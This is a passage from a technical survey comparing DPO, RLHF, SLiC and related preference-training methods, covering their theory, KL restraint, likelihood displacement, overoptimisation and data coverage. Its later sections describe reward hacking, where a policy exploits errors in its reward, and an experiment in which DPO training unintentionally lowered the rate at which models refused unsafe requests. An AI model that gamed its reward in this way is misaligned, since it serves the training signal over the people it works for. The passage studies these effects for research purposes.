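Here ∝ means "proportional to", and q* is a value that also depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. For the last token, q* is the reward of the whole response. For any earlier token it is

q*(y_t) = β log(average of exp(q*(next token)/β))

where the average runs over the next tokens that the reference model would write.

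Suppose responses are two tokens long and β = 1. The reward is 2 for a good second token and 0 for a bad one. The reference model writes a good second token 10% of the time after the first token M and 50% of the time after N. The value of M is log(0.1 · e² + 0.9), or 0.49, and that of N is 1.43. The best policy therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of N over M by about 2.6, even though the first token doesn't affect the reward.

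The reward model only has to recognise a good second token. The DPO policy also has to learn the values 0.49 and 1.43, which combine the reward with the reference model's behaviour. Changing the reference model would change these values but not the reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* argues that a policy is therefore more likely than a reward model of the same size to lack the capacity to represent its target.

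RLHF's final policy must represent the same token values, so RLHF doesn't avoid this difficulty altogether. Its advantage is that it needs human comparisons only to learn the reward, and can then work out the token values from as many sampled responses as the developer is able to generate. DPO has to learn both the reward and the token values from the labelled pairs.

### A task with a simple reward

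The paper proves this argument for an artificial task in which each response has two tokens. The first token has d features, but only k of them count directly towards the reward. The reward also includes a feature of the whole response, constructed to contain a mixture of all d features of the first token.

A reward model can read the mixture from the finished response, so it has to learn only k weights. When a policy chooses the second token, the mixture is the same for every token it could pick, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The policy therefore has to account for the mixture when it chooses the first token, which takes d weights.

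The paper measures error as the average squared mistake in the predicted reward differences on the training pairs. Suppose d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 10 million. The theorems don't specify the constants, so this example gives only orders of magnitude.

| Method | Error | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model restricted to k non-zero weights (the ℓ0-constrained estimator) | At most about k·log d/n | 0.000007 |
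| Reward model with a penalty on large weights (the ℓ1-regularised estimator) | At most about √(k·log d/n) | 0.003 |
| DPO, with any estimator | At least about d/n | 0.0001 |

By this measure, the restricted reward model is about 14 times as accurate as DPO. The example uses n = 10 million pairs because the lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least of the order of d² log d, which is about 7 million here. Ten million pairs is roughly 150 times the size of OpenAI's Reddit dataset.

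The result has limited practical meaning for several reasons. The restricted estimator has to find the best 10 of 1,000 features, which can be chosen in about 10²³ ways. The penalised estimator is practical to compute, but its guarantee is weaker than DPO's lower bound wherever that bound applies, so the guarantee doesn't prove an advantage over DPO. Rewards may also depend on a larger share of the features than in the example. The paper cites a measurement by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model needed between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, that would reduce the advantage to a factor of 2 to 3.5.

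The comparison also favors the reward model, because one of its features already contains the mixture, while DPO has to learn the mixture from labels. If an estimator for DPO were given the mixture in advance, it could search for the k departures from it, and a lemma in the paper's appendix would then give it the same error rate as the reward model. Ordinary DPO training does not have this information, so the example still illustrates a real difficulty, but the construction does not support a claim about "any estimator".

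The setup is equally specific in other ways. Both methods receive the correct weights for the second token, and every training response repeats its first token as its second. The theorems also don't extend directly to three or more tokens. The difference between the methods is smaller in the final policies. With the same numbers, RLHF's score falls short of the optimum by at most about 0.08 and DPO's by at least about 0.1. These bounds are too close to mean much when the constants are unknown.

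### Tests with GPT-2

The paper also reports experiments with GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model with 774 million parameters. The data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of answers labeled by which is better and which is safer. An existing model that scores harmlessness served as the true reward. The researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block of layers and its output layer. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

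| Policy | Reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | The true reward | RLHF pulled ahead as rewards grew |
| Half frozen | The true reward | RLHF did better |
| Fully trained | Weak | Online DPO did better |
| Half frozen | Weak | Online DPO did better |

The first row is consistent with the theory, even though both methods should reach the same optimum. The paper also proves that online DPO's loss only approximates the RLHF objective during training, even with the PILAF sampler, and that the approximation can get worse as rewards get larger. When the researchers multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF's advantage grew with the multiplier, as the theorem suggests.

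A separate test compared ordinary DPO's implicit reward with a reward model, both trained from the same SFT model on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. All the models fitted at least 85% of their training pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model did better than the implicit reward for both "better" and "safer" labels.

These experiments support the mechanism but provide little evidence about which row applies to a typical developer. The researchers created the weaknesses themselves, and they attribute RLHF's loss in the last row to a reward model that was too weak. The four comparisons in the table used online DPO, so they don't test ordinary DPO on fixed pairs. The researchers also acknowledge that their models are small.

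### Judging responses and writing them

Swamy and colleagues ask why developers keep finding that it helps to train a separate reward model. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it learned from, and sampling new responses from the policy adds no human judgements. They also prove that training a separate reward model brings no benefit if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards.

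One experiment on this question trained Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, on the Reddit summaries. It used the DPO loss throughout, so a difference between optimisers couldn't explain the results. One policy trained on the human-labelled pairs. For the other, a separate reward model was first trained on those same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then generated 25 summaries for each post, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new training pair. With three seeds and GPT-4o as judge, the second approach won clearly. A round of this second approach also improved a policy that had already finished ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

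The reward models themselves differed in the same direction. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds, all trained on the same data:

- a separate reward model that gives the whole summary one score
- a language model whose score is the sum of its token log-probabilities, with no reference model
- a DPO model, whose implicit reward does include the reference model

The separate reward model predicted held-out human choices best and the DPO model worst. The models ranked in the same order when each picked the best of many summaries, which tested them on text unlike the human-labelled data. Huang and colleagues had also found implicit rewards less accurate on the Reddit task. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Razin and colleagues found the same weakness in newer Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and studied how it arises during training.

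Swamy and colleagues explain these results by proposing that good summaries are easier to recognise than to write, just as a route through a maze is easier to check than to find. If so, a reward model can learn the simple rule for recognising them from fewer labels. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies. In principle DPO could search the smaller set too, but the researchers know of no way to restrict it without first training a reward model.

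One piece of evidence is that the reward model's size made little difference. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. The researchers also tested rival explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the generated pairs barely improved the results, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply make training easier. The advantage over a finished DPO policy remained when all the labelled summaries came from the SFT model, so it didn't depend on the reward model learning from more varied text.

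The paper fairly describes this explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. The experiment can't fully separate ease of learning from a difference in what the models can represent, because a separate reward model has its own output layer and doesn't have to build its score from token probabilities. The experiment also didn't use PPO, so it shows the value of combining a reward model with newly sampled responses, not of the whole RLHF procedure.

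### Constructed cases and weak reward models

A defender of the equivalence can reply that the separation theorems prove only that there are examples where it fails. The policy that kept writing C had one adjustable number, whereas a large language model has billions and could easily lower the probability of C while leaving A and B alone. The argument about token values is harder to dismiss because it applies to any model that writes one token after another, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a large policy loses.

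The defender can also point out that reward models are often the weak part of RLHF. When OpenAI extended the method to written instructions, its reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion. If a reward model of that size can't represent people's preferences, the theory favours DPO. But if judging is easier than writing, 6 billion parameters may be enough, and the result on reward-model size from Swamy and colleagues suggests that they were enough for Reddit summaries.

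The measurements of reward accuracy are more persuasive than the theorems. Several groups found that a separate reward model learns more from the same labels than a DPO policy does, although most of the detailed tests used small models and one summarising task. A more accurate reward model gives RLHF a better objective, but PPO may not optimise it well, and only full comparisons of trained policies can show how often PPO succeeds.

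### The hinge loss

None of this work directly covers SLiC. Nika and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues use the logistic loss, and the latter mention SLiC-HF only in passing, as another method that trains on fixed pairs. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* says its results extend to other models of how people choose, such as the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal distribution, but it doesn't cover the hinge loss.

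The equality for models with the same limits also holds between normalised SLiC and RLHF with a hinge-trained reward model, because the proof, like that of Theorem 1 in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, doesn't depend on the shape of the loss.

The result is different for a weak policy. In the example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the hinge loss is equally low for every policy whose implicit rewards for A and B differ by no more than 1. These policies range from the reference model, which scores 0.667, to one that writes A more than 99% of the time and scores 0.887. The average gradient is zero when training starts at the reference model, so training would probably end near DPO's answer. Fewer policies minimise the ranking term in SLiC-HF as published, with δ = 1, because the log-probabilities themselves can differ by no more than 1. All of these policies still write C at least 30% of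 the time.

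## Whether the methods keep the model equally close to its starting point

RLHF, DPO and normalised SLiC all use a number β to keep the policy near the reference model, and the equivalence results assume the same β for each method. SLiC-HF as published has no β and relies on its imitation term. In RLHF, β multiplies a KL divergence estimated from the policy's own responses. In a direct method, β only multiplies the log-ratio difference ρ on the training pairs. The same β may therefore keep the policy closer to the reference model in one method than in another.

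### When one response always wins

Azar and colleagues consider two responses, one of which every annotator prefers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only an infinite difference in reward gives a preference probability of 1. The optimum for RLHF and DPO then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whether β is 0.1 or 100. If the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5, the penalty for never producing the losing response is only β · log 2, which can't outweigh an infinite difference in reward.

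Such certainty often comes from having too few labels. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and with only one annotator the result is always unanimous.

RLHF has the same flaw in theory, because the reward that best fits these labels is also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted and keeps its scores finite. When the reward difference is finite, β again limits how far the model moves from the reference model. The hinge and squared losses have a similar effect by design, because they reach their minimum at a finite margin. The table gives the losing response's final probability when the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5.

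| Method | β = 3 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO at its optimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RLHF, if the reward model stops at a difference of 3 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 10⁻¹³ |
| Normalised SLiC or IPO | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |

The figures for normalised SLiC are based on the assumption that training starts at the reference model and stops once the loss reaches zero. Even a finite margin can be very wide. With β = 0.1, all the methods practically eliminate the losing response.

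Stopping DPO training early can keep the model closer to its starting point, as an underfitted reward model does in RLHF. If training stops when the preferred response leads by 3 in implicit reward, the DPO policy is identical to the RLHF policy in the second row. In this example, RLHF's advantage therefore comes from how developers train reward models, not from its objective.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* repeats one of Azar and colleagues' experiments with three responses, in which the first always beats the other two and the second always beats the third. With β = 1, the logistic loss pushed the policy towards always giving the first response. The hinge and squared losses kept it closer to the uniform reference model. The squared loss is lowest when the three responses have probabilities of 0.563, 0.289 and 0.148, and the hinge loss first reaches zero at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

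### The penalty inside a direct method's loss

A direct method's loss contains no explicit KL term, so its restraint must come from the shape of the loss curve f. *Generalized Preference Optimization* examines that shape with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a point from its slope and curvature there. Around ρ = 0, where training starts, the loss is approximately

f(0) + f′(0)β · (average of ρ) + ½f″(0)β² · (average of ρ²)

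The slope f′(0) is negative, so lowering the middle term means raising ρ, which favours the preferred responses. The last term is a squared penalty that grows as ρ moves away from zero in either direction. The strength of this penalty relative to the middle term depends on β and the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|.

| Loss | Slope f′(0) | Curvature f″(0) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
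| Squared (IPO) | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge (normalised SLiC) | −1 | 0 | Expansion fails |

Near the reference model, DPO therefore behaves like IPO with half the β. If 60% of people prefer a response, its optimal lead in implicit reward is 0.405 under DPO and 0.2 under IPO, close to the predicted factor of two. The approximation becomes inaccurate for stronger preferences. At 99% agreement, it gives a lead of 1.96 for DPO, while the exact value is 4.6.

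The hinge loss is linear around zero, so its expansion there contains no penalty term. Only the kink at βρ = 1, where the gradient drops to zero, limits how far the loss moves the model from its starting point.

### The same penalty on different responses

The KL penalty in RLHF also turns out to be a squared penalty, but on different responses. For a single response, the relevant quantity is its log-ratio, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). *Generalized Preference Optimization* shows that

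∇KL(π, π_ref) = average of ∇[½(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))²]

where the average runs over responses y from the current policy, and the gradient leaves that choice of responses fixed. If the policy starts to favour an odd new response, that response soon appears among the samples and the penalty pushes it back. A direct method applies its penalty to the training pairs, whatever the policy now writes.

In the earlier example, where annotators compare only A with B, the policies (0.380, 0.620, 0) and (0.038, 0.062, 0.9) have the same DPO loss and the same squared penalty. But their KL divergences from the reference model, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), are 0.35 and 1.16. If the reference model gave C a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and kept the same ratio of A to B, the second policy's divergence would be about 41.

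*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that this divergence can be unbounded for DPO and IPO when the reference policy does not cover the responses well, and conjectures the same for other offline methods that contrast two responses. It calls the equivalence of DPO and RLHF "folklore" that often rests on the unrealistic assumption that the implicit reward is accurate for every possible response. A model trained on a dataset can at best be accurate on responses like those in the data.

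A penalty that is lowest at the reference model may still fail to lead the policy back there. *Generalized Preference Optimization* illustrates this with an example in which responses are points on a line. The reference distribution has three bumps, at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the training data come from three narrower bumps at random positions. The policy is a copy of the reference distribution, shifted left or right by an amount c. Both the KL divergence and the squared penalty are zero at c = 0. But the squared penalty also has other local minima, some far from zero, because a shifted policy can happen to match the reference distribution at the few places where there are data. Gradient descent could settle in one of these minima while the KL divergence stays high.

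Training begins at the reference model, where the KL divergence and the squared penalty rise and fall together. The researchers tested how long this lasts by training a T5 model on the Reddit summaries with the squared loss and recording both quantities. In the region where they moved together, the KL divergence ran from about 0.3 to 32 and the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2, so the divergence was roughly ten times as large as the penalty. The top of that region is more than twice the KL divergence of 14 that Stiennon and colleagues measured for their final PPO policy. With small values of β, the squared penalty grew quickly and the two quantities were much less closely related. A developer can therefore limit the KL divergence indirectly, but only while the policy stays fairly close to the reference model.

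The KL divergence also depended on the loss. With small β, the losses differed little. With large β, the squared loss kept the typical divergence lowest, followed by the hinge loss, while the logistic and exponential losses allowed more drift. The ratio in the Taylor expansion can't fully explain this order, since it is the same for the exponential and squared losses. How a loss behaves when the lead is already large also matters, because the exponential loss, like the logistic, keeps widening it.

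Developers can compensate for these differences by tuning β. In a test with a synthetic judge, the squared loss performed best at a β of about 1 and most other losses at about 10, but they reached similar peak quality at a similar KL divergence. The number of training steps also affects divergence, since a policy with a small β passes through low divergences before reaching high ones. Comparing DPO with normalised SLiC at one shared β may therefore only show which method that value suits better.

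RLHF's penalty at least acts on the policy's own responses, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay close to its starting point either. Two small PPO policies drifted despite the penalty in experiments by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues.

### How preferred responses become less likely

A direct method's loss depends on the gap between two log-probabilities, so the loss can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely, provided the rejected response's log-probability drops more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and trace it to how language models represent text.

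A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector, and the inner product of that vector with the hidden embedding is the token's score. The model turns these scores into probabilities. Training on a pair of one-token responses moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common, so a third token's score can rise more than the preferred token's.

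Suppose a model has only three possible answers and learns to prefer "No" to "Never". The difference between their vectors is (0, 1), and training moves the hidden embedding one unit in that direction.

| Answer | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, −1) | −1 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
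| Yes | (−3, 2) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the label requires, but the most likely answer is now "Yes".

In this example, SLiC-HF's ranking term with δ = 1 stops almost at once, with "No" at 0.597, because the model already preferred "No" by a margin of 0.69. Normalised SLiC with β = 1 stops at the last column of the table. With β = 0.1 it continues until ρ reaches 10, by which time "Yes" has nearly all the probability. DPO never stops if all the labels favour "No". SLiC-HF has the advantage of staying close to its starting point only when the SFT model already ranks the pair nearly correctly.

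The example moves only the hidden embedding, whereas real training also changes the token vectors, which favours the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed and training uses one such pair, the preferred token can never become less likely. In a real model, the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Their experiments show that the harmful effect can be the stronger one. They trained three models with DPO, each time on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell by more, from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability moved mostly to variants such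 as lowercase "yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden embeddings. They add up the embeddings along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. They then trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores. Preferred responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained log-probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

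In the most serious case, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that the models had written themselves. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training on two similar refusals moved probability onto compliant answers, and the share of training prompts refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

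Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, offer another explanation. They calculate that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the DPO loss becomes far more sensitive to that probability than to the preferred response's, so training ends up only suppressing the rejected response. In their toy network with four prompts and ten responses, the preferred responses first gained probability and then lost it, while responses outside the data gained. The calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment because it measures sensitivity to raw probabilities, and the DPO loss is always equally sensitive to the two responses' log-probabilities.

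Razin and colleagues' analysis of likelihood displacement covers the hinge loss in SLiC's published form, which has no reference model, although their experiments tested only DPO and IPO. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect SLiC-HF's ranking term to avoid the problem, except that the term stops changing the model once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

### Whether imitation prevents the fall

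SLiC-HF's imitation term might still help. Razin and colleagues prove that adding an imitation term for the preferred response always pushes that response's log-probability up. In their refusal experiment, adding such a term prevented the drop in refusal rates, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates by more.

The result carries over to SLiC-HF only if the target text y_ref is the preferred response. Zhao and colleagues tested two targets. One is the best-ranked candidate, which is the preferred response in some of the pairs, and in those pairs the term protects it directly. The other is a summary from the SFT dataset. This is a different text, so imitating it helps the preferred response only as far as the model treats the two alike. If the targets resemble the SFT model's output, the term would also oppose the shift towards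 "Yes" in the example. How well it does so depends on its weight λ, and Razin and colleagues did not test SLiC-HF's version of the term.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes likelihood displacement as a critical issue for direct methods, but a fall in the preferred response's probability is not always a fault. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses first. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio is roughly −KL(π_ref, π). This value must fall when the policy moves away from the reference model, even if the policy improves. In their experiments, summaries improved at first as the value fell and got worse only later. Razin and colleagues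 add that the preferred response's probability can fall even without initial fine-tuning, so this explanation is only partial.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Overoptimisation means that further training makes a model worse by the true standard, even as it does better by the standard used in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for RLHF by letting a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised policies against the second model, and scored the results with the first. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the formula

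R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π, π_ref)

and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score rises until log d = a/b − 1, then falls.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC. Their SLiC is normalised SLiC, although they label it SLiC-HF. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons, using seven values of β for each method. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

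With DPO, IPO and normalised SLiC, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many of the policies with the weakest KL constraint peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. DPO and normalised SLiC performed similarly. IPO reached lower divergences at the same β and its quality declined less, with little or no decline in the largest model. The smallest models moved furthest from their starting point and began to get worse almost immediately.

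Gao and colleagues' formula from RLHF also fitted these curves, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data confirm a rise and fall but don't support this formula in particular.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* ran an experiment closer to that of Gao and colleagues, in which an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled the whole dataset and then judged the results. Quality still rose and then fell for every loss, so a mismatch between the human labellers and the judge can't be the only cause. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), online versions of the direct methods also overoptimise, although they reach higher quality at a given divergence.

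*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) proves that the KL divergence itself is too weak to prevent overfitting when the training pairs are fixed, and proposes a one-line change to DPO based on the χ² divergence. This measure averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so it rises far more when the policy moves probability onto responses that are unlikely under the reference model. In the earlier example of a policy that moves half its probability onto a response with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, the KL divergence was about 22, but the χ² divergence would be about 2.5 × 10¹⁹. The method's guarantee against overoptimisation requires the data to cover only the good policy one hopes to find, not every policy that training might visit.

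Raising β may not be a safe remedy either, at least for models that will be trained further. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative offline training makes reward hacking worse when a reasoning model later trains online.

None of these measurements covers SLiC-HF as published, and its curve could look quite different.

### Explicit and implicit reward hacking

In reward hacking, a policy earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of writing better responses. An early conjecture was that DPO had only moved this problem from an explicit reward model to the implicit reward. The hump-shaped curves match what the conjecture predicts, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the decline at high KL divergence as common to PPO and the direct methods.

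Evidence on length also supports it. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a DPO model's own summaries predicted their implicit reward. The link was stronger in smaller models and in more tightly restrained ones, which suggests that a model with limited room to change relies on simple features of the data. This resembles the behaviour of the PPO policies that gained reward by writing more. But length can't fully explain overoptimisation, because adding a length correction to the DPO loss didn't stop it.

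The conjecture is hard to refute in its broadest form. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) relies on the result from the equivalence proofs that every policy is the best one for its own implicit reward. Any bad policy therefore "exploits" its implicit reward by definition. A more useful version of the conjecture would be that training finds and reinforces errors in the reward. This happens in PPO when the policy writes a poor response, the reward model overrates it, and the update makes that response more likely.

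DPO on fixed pairs can't do this, because the policy generates no responses to be scored during training. Rafailov and colleagues instead blame the loss for allowing many policies that fit the same comparisons, including some that put a lot of probability on responses outside the data. They tested this with a small network that chose one of three actions at each step and learned from a single preference between two sequences. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, both sequences became less likely, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

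The conjecture is therefore right about the symptom and, in the case of length, about some of the flaws that the implicit reward picks up from the data. But the mechanism and the warning signs are different. With RLHF, a developer can see the reward model's score rise while the sampled text gets worse. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between summary quality and either the training loss or the implicit reward's accuracy, so a developer using a direct method has to judge the text itself.

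## Whether it matters which model wrote the compared responses

Comparisons of DPO with RLHF usually change both the loss and the source of the responses. DPO typically trains on pairs collected before training, often from other models, while PPO trains on responses that the policy has just written. If PPO does better, either difference could be the reason.

| Method | Writer of the responses that train the policy | Judge |
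|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | The current policy | Reward model |
| DPO as usually run | Other models, before training | People |
| SLiC-HF-direct | Other models, before training | People |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank | The SFT model, before training | Labelling model |
| Online DPO | The current policy | Reward model or another automatic judge |

Changing which model writes the responses usually also changes who or what judges them. People can label a fixed set of pairs once, but they can't easily label thousands of new responses during training, so methods that generate new responses rely on a model trained on the earlier labels to judge them. Experiments have to separate the effect of the new judge from the effect of the new responses.

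### What the training pairs need to cover

Coverage is the extent to which the training pairs include the kinds of response that the policy might come to produce. Suppose the reference model writes A half the time and B half the time, and gives C, a string of gibberish, a probability of 10⁻²⁰. As in an earlier example, annotators compare A with B and never see C. If 73% of them prefer B and β = 1, these two policies have the same DPO loss:

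| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum | 0.269 | 0.731 | almost 0 |
| Another DPO optimum | 0.243 | 0.662 | 0.095 |

The loss depends only on the ratio of B to A, which is e in both rows, so training on the stored pairs doesn't push C back down. The hinge losses in normalised SLiC and SLiC-HF are also the same for both policies. With targets from the reference model, SLiC-HF's imitation term is 0.1λ higher in the second row, so it discourages the increase in C only slightly.

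If a policy trained on its own responses, C would soon appear in the training pairs. The policy would generate C almost 10% of the time, so about 18% of newly sampled pairs would contain it. The loss would then lower C's probability, as long as the judge recognises gibberish.

*The Importance of Online Data* formalizes this difference in two theorems, for the case where the reference model wrote the training pairs. It measures coverage as the largest ratio of any response's probability under a policy to its probability under the reference model. Global coverage requires a limit on this ratio for every possible policy, while local coverage requires one only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

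Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. DPO falls short of the best possible score on the RLHF objective by at most on the order of C_global · √ε, and RLHF by at most on the order of C_local · √ε, where the constants are the limits just described. DPO needs global coverage because, without it, some policies that fit the pairs well score arbitrarily badly.

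Local coverage can be enough for RLHF because its penalty limits how far the best policy moves from the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, no policy's average reward can exceed the reference model's by more than 2R. The RLHF policy does at least as well as the reference model on the full objective, reward minus penalty, so its penalty can't exceed its gain in reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model is therefore at most 2R/β. DPO's implicit reward has no such bound.

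The two constants differ most when the reference model never writes C. The global constant is then infinite, but the local constant is only 2, because a policy with a finite KL divergence can't write C and can at most double the probability of A or B. Real language models give every string some probability, and the local constant can then be nearly as large as the global one. With a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ for C, the second policy in the table has a KL divergence of only about 4.2 but makes C almost 10¹⁹ times as likely. The paper acknowledges that a moderate KL divergence can hide a huge ratio, and it assumes that the local constant is reasonably small.

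An unseen response that gains probability may be a good one. In one of the paper's simulations, 16 numerical features described each of 100 responses, and the preference pairs covered only 50 of them. Both DPO and an online reinforcement learning method raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. The policy could infer the quality of unseen responses from the features they shared with the others. When the researchers removed the features and treated every response as unrelated to the rest, DPO still moved probability onto unseen responses, but regardless of their quality. How much a language model's preference data covers therefore depends partly on how well the model generalises from one text to another.

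Online samples can help even without new labels. The paper's method, HyPO, applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's responses. In tests on the Reddit summaries with Pythia models, HyPO raised the win rate and reduced the drift, on average over three random seeds.

| Model size | Method | GPT-4 win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
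| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's win rates were still lower than those other researchers had reported for PPO. The HyPO paper suggests that a separate reward model may generalise better, which would fit the measurements by Swamy and colleagues.

### SLiC-HF's own evidence

The source of the responses made a difference in the first SLiC-HF experiments. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on the stored comparisons, the ranking loss fell as it should, but the model's summaries kept getting longer, while sample-and-rank training converged reliably. They suspect direct training did worse because other models wrote the stored summaries, which may be unlike anything the SFT model would produce.

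The explanation is plausible but untested, because the two variants also used different judges and different sets of posts. The drift did little damage to the reported win rate because Zhao and colleagues used their ranking model to choose the checkpoint. A developer who trained for a fixed number of steps without such a model might have ended up with a lower win rate.

### Rejection sampling

Liu and colleagues regard preference training as a way to estimate the RLHF optimum, π*, and argue that the most useful pairs would come from π* rather than from stored data or SFT samples. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough policy, the source would matter little as long as the pairs covered all the relevant responses. When labels are limited, it makes sense to compare responses that the final policy is likely to write.

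Nobody can sample from π* before finding it, but its formula, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, suggests a way to approximate it. Their method, statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), works as follows for each prompt:

1. The SFT model generates 64 candidate responses.
2. A ranking model, which has learned from the human comparisons, estimates each candidate's chance of beating a baseline response from the SFT model. The log-odds of winning serve as the reward r.
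3. The program finds r_max, the highest reward among the candidates it has not yet accepted.
4. For each of these candidates it draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and accepts the candidate if u < exp((r − r_max)/β).
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has eight responses.
6. It groups the eight into pairs, the ranking model labels each pair, and the policy trains on the result.

The SFT model writes a response y with probability π_ref(y), and the filter then keeps it with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The procedure works because the product of these two probabilities is proportional to π*(y).

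The value of β controls how much the filter trusts the reward. The table gives the chance of acceptance in the first round.

| Reward below the best candidate's | β = 5 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

With a very large β, the filter accepts every candidate, so the pairs are ordinary SFT samples. As β approaches zero, the filter accepts only the highest-scoring candidates, including any that the ranking model scores too high. Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the Reddit summaries, and 0.5 worked best.

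RSO only partly reaches its target, because its pairs come from somewhere between the SFT model and the loss's optimum. Choosing among 64 candidates can make a response at most 64 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, whereas a typical summary from OpenAI's PPO policy was about a million times as likely as under OpenAI's SFT model. DPO would also use the filter's β in the loss, but Liu and colleagues used 0.05, which puts the optimum much further from the SFT model than the distribution that the filter imitates.

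### Three losses and three sources

Liu and colleagues then trained T5 policies with 770 million parameters, using every combination of three losses and three data sources. They used the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which people chose the more helpful of two assistant replies. Each score is the percentage of prompts on which the language model PaLM 2-L chose the policy's response over the target text in the dataset.

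| Task | Loss | Stored pairs | SFT samples | RSO samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Logistic, with π_ref (DPO) | 67.7 | 69.0 | 71.9 |
| Summaries | Hinge, with π_ref (normalised SLiC) | 66.6 | 68.5 | 70.8 |
| Summaries | Hinge, without π_ref | 60.5 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| Helpfulness | Logistic, with π_ref (DPO) | 24.0 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
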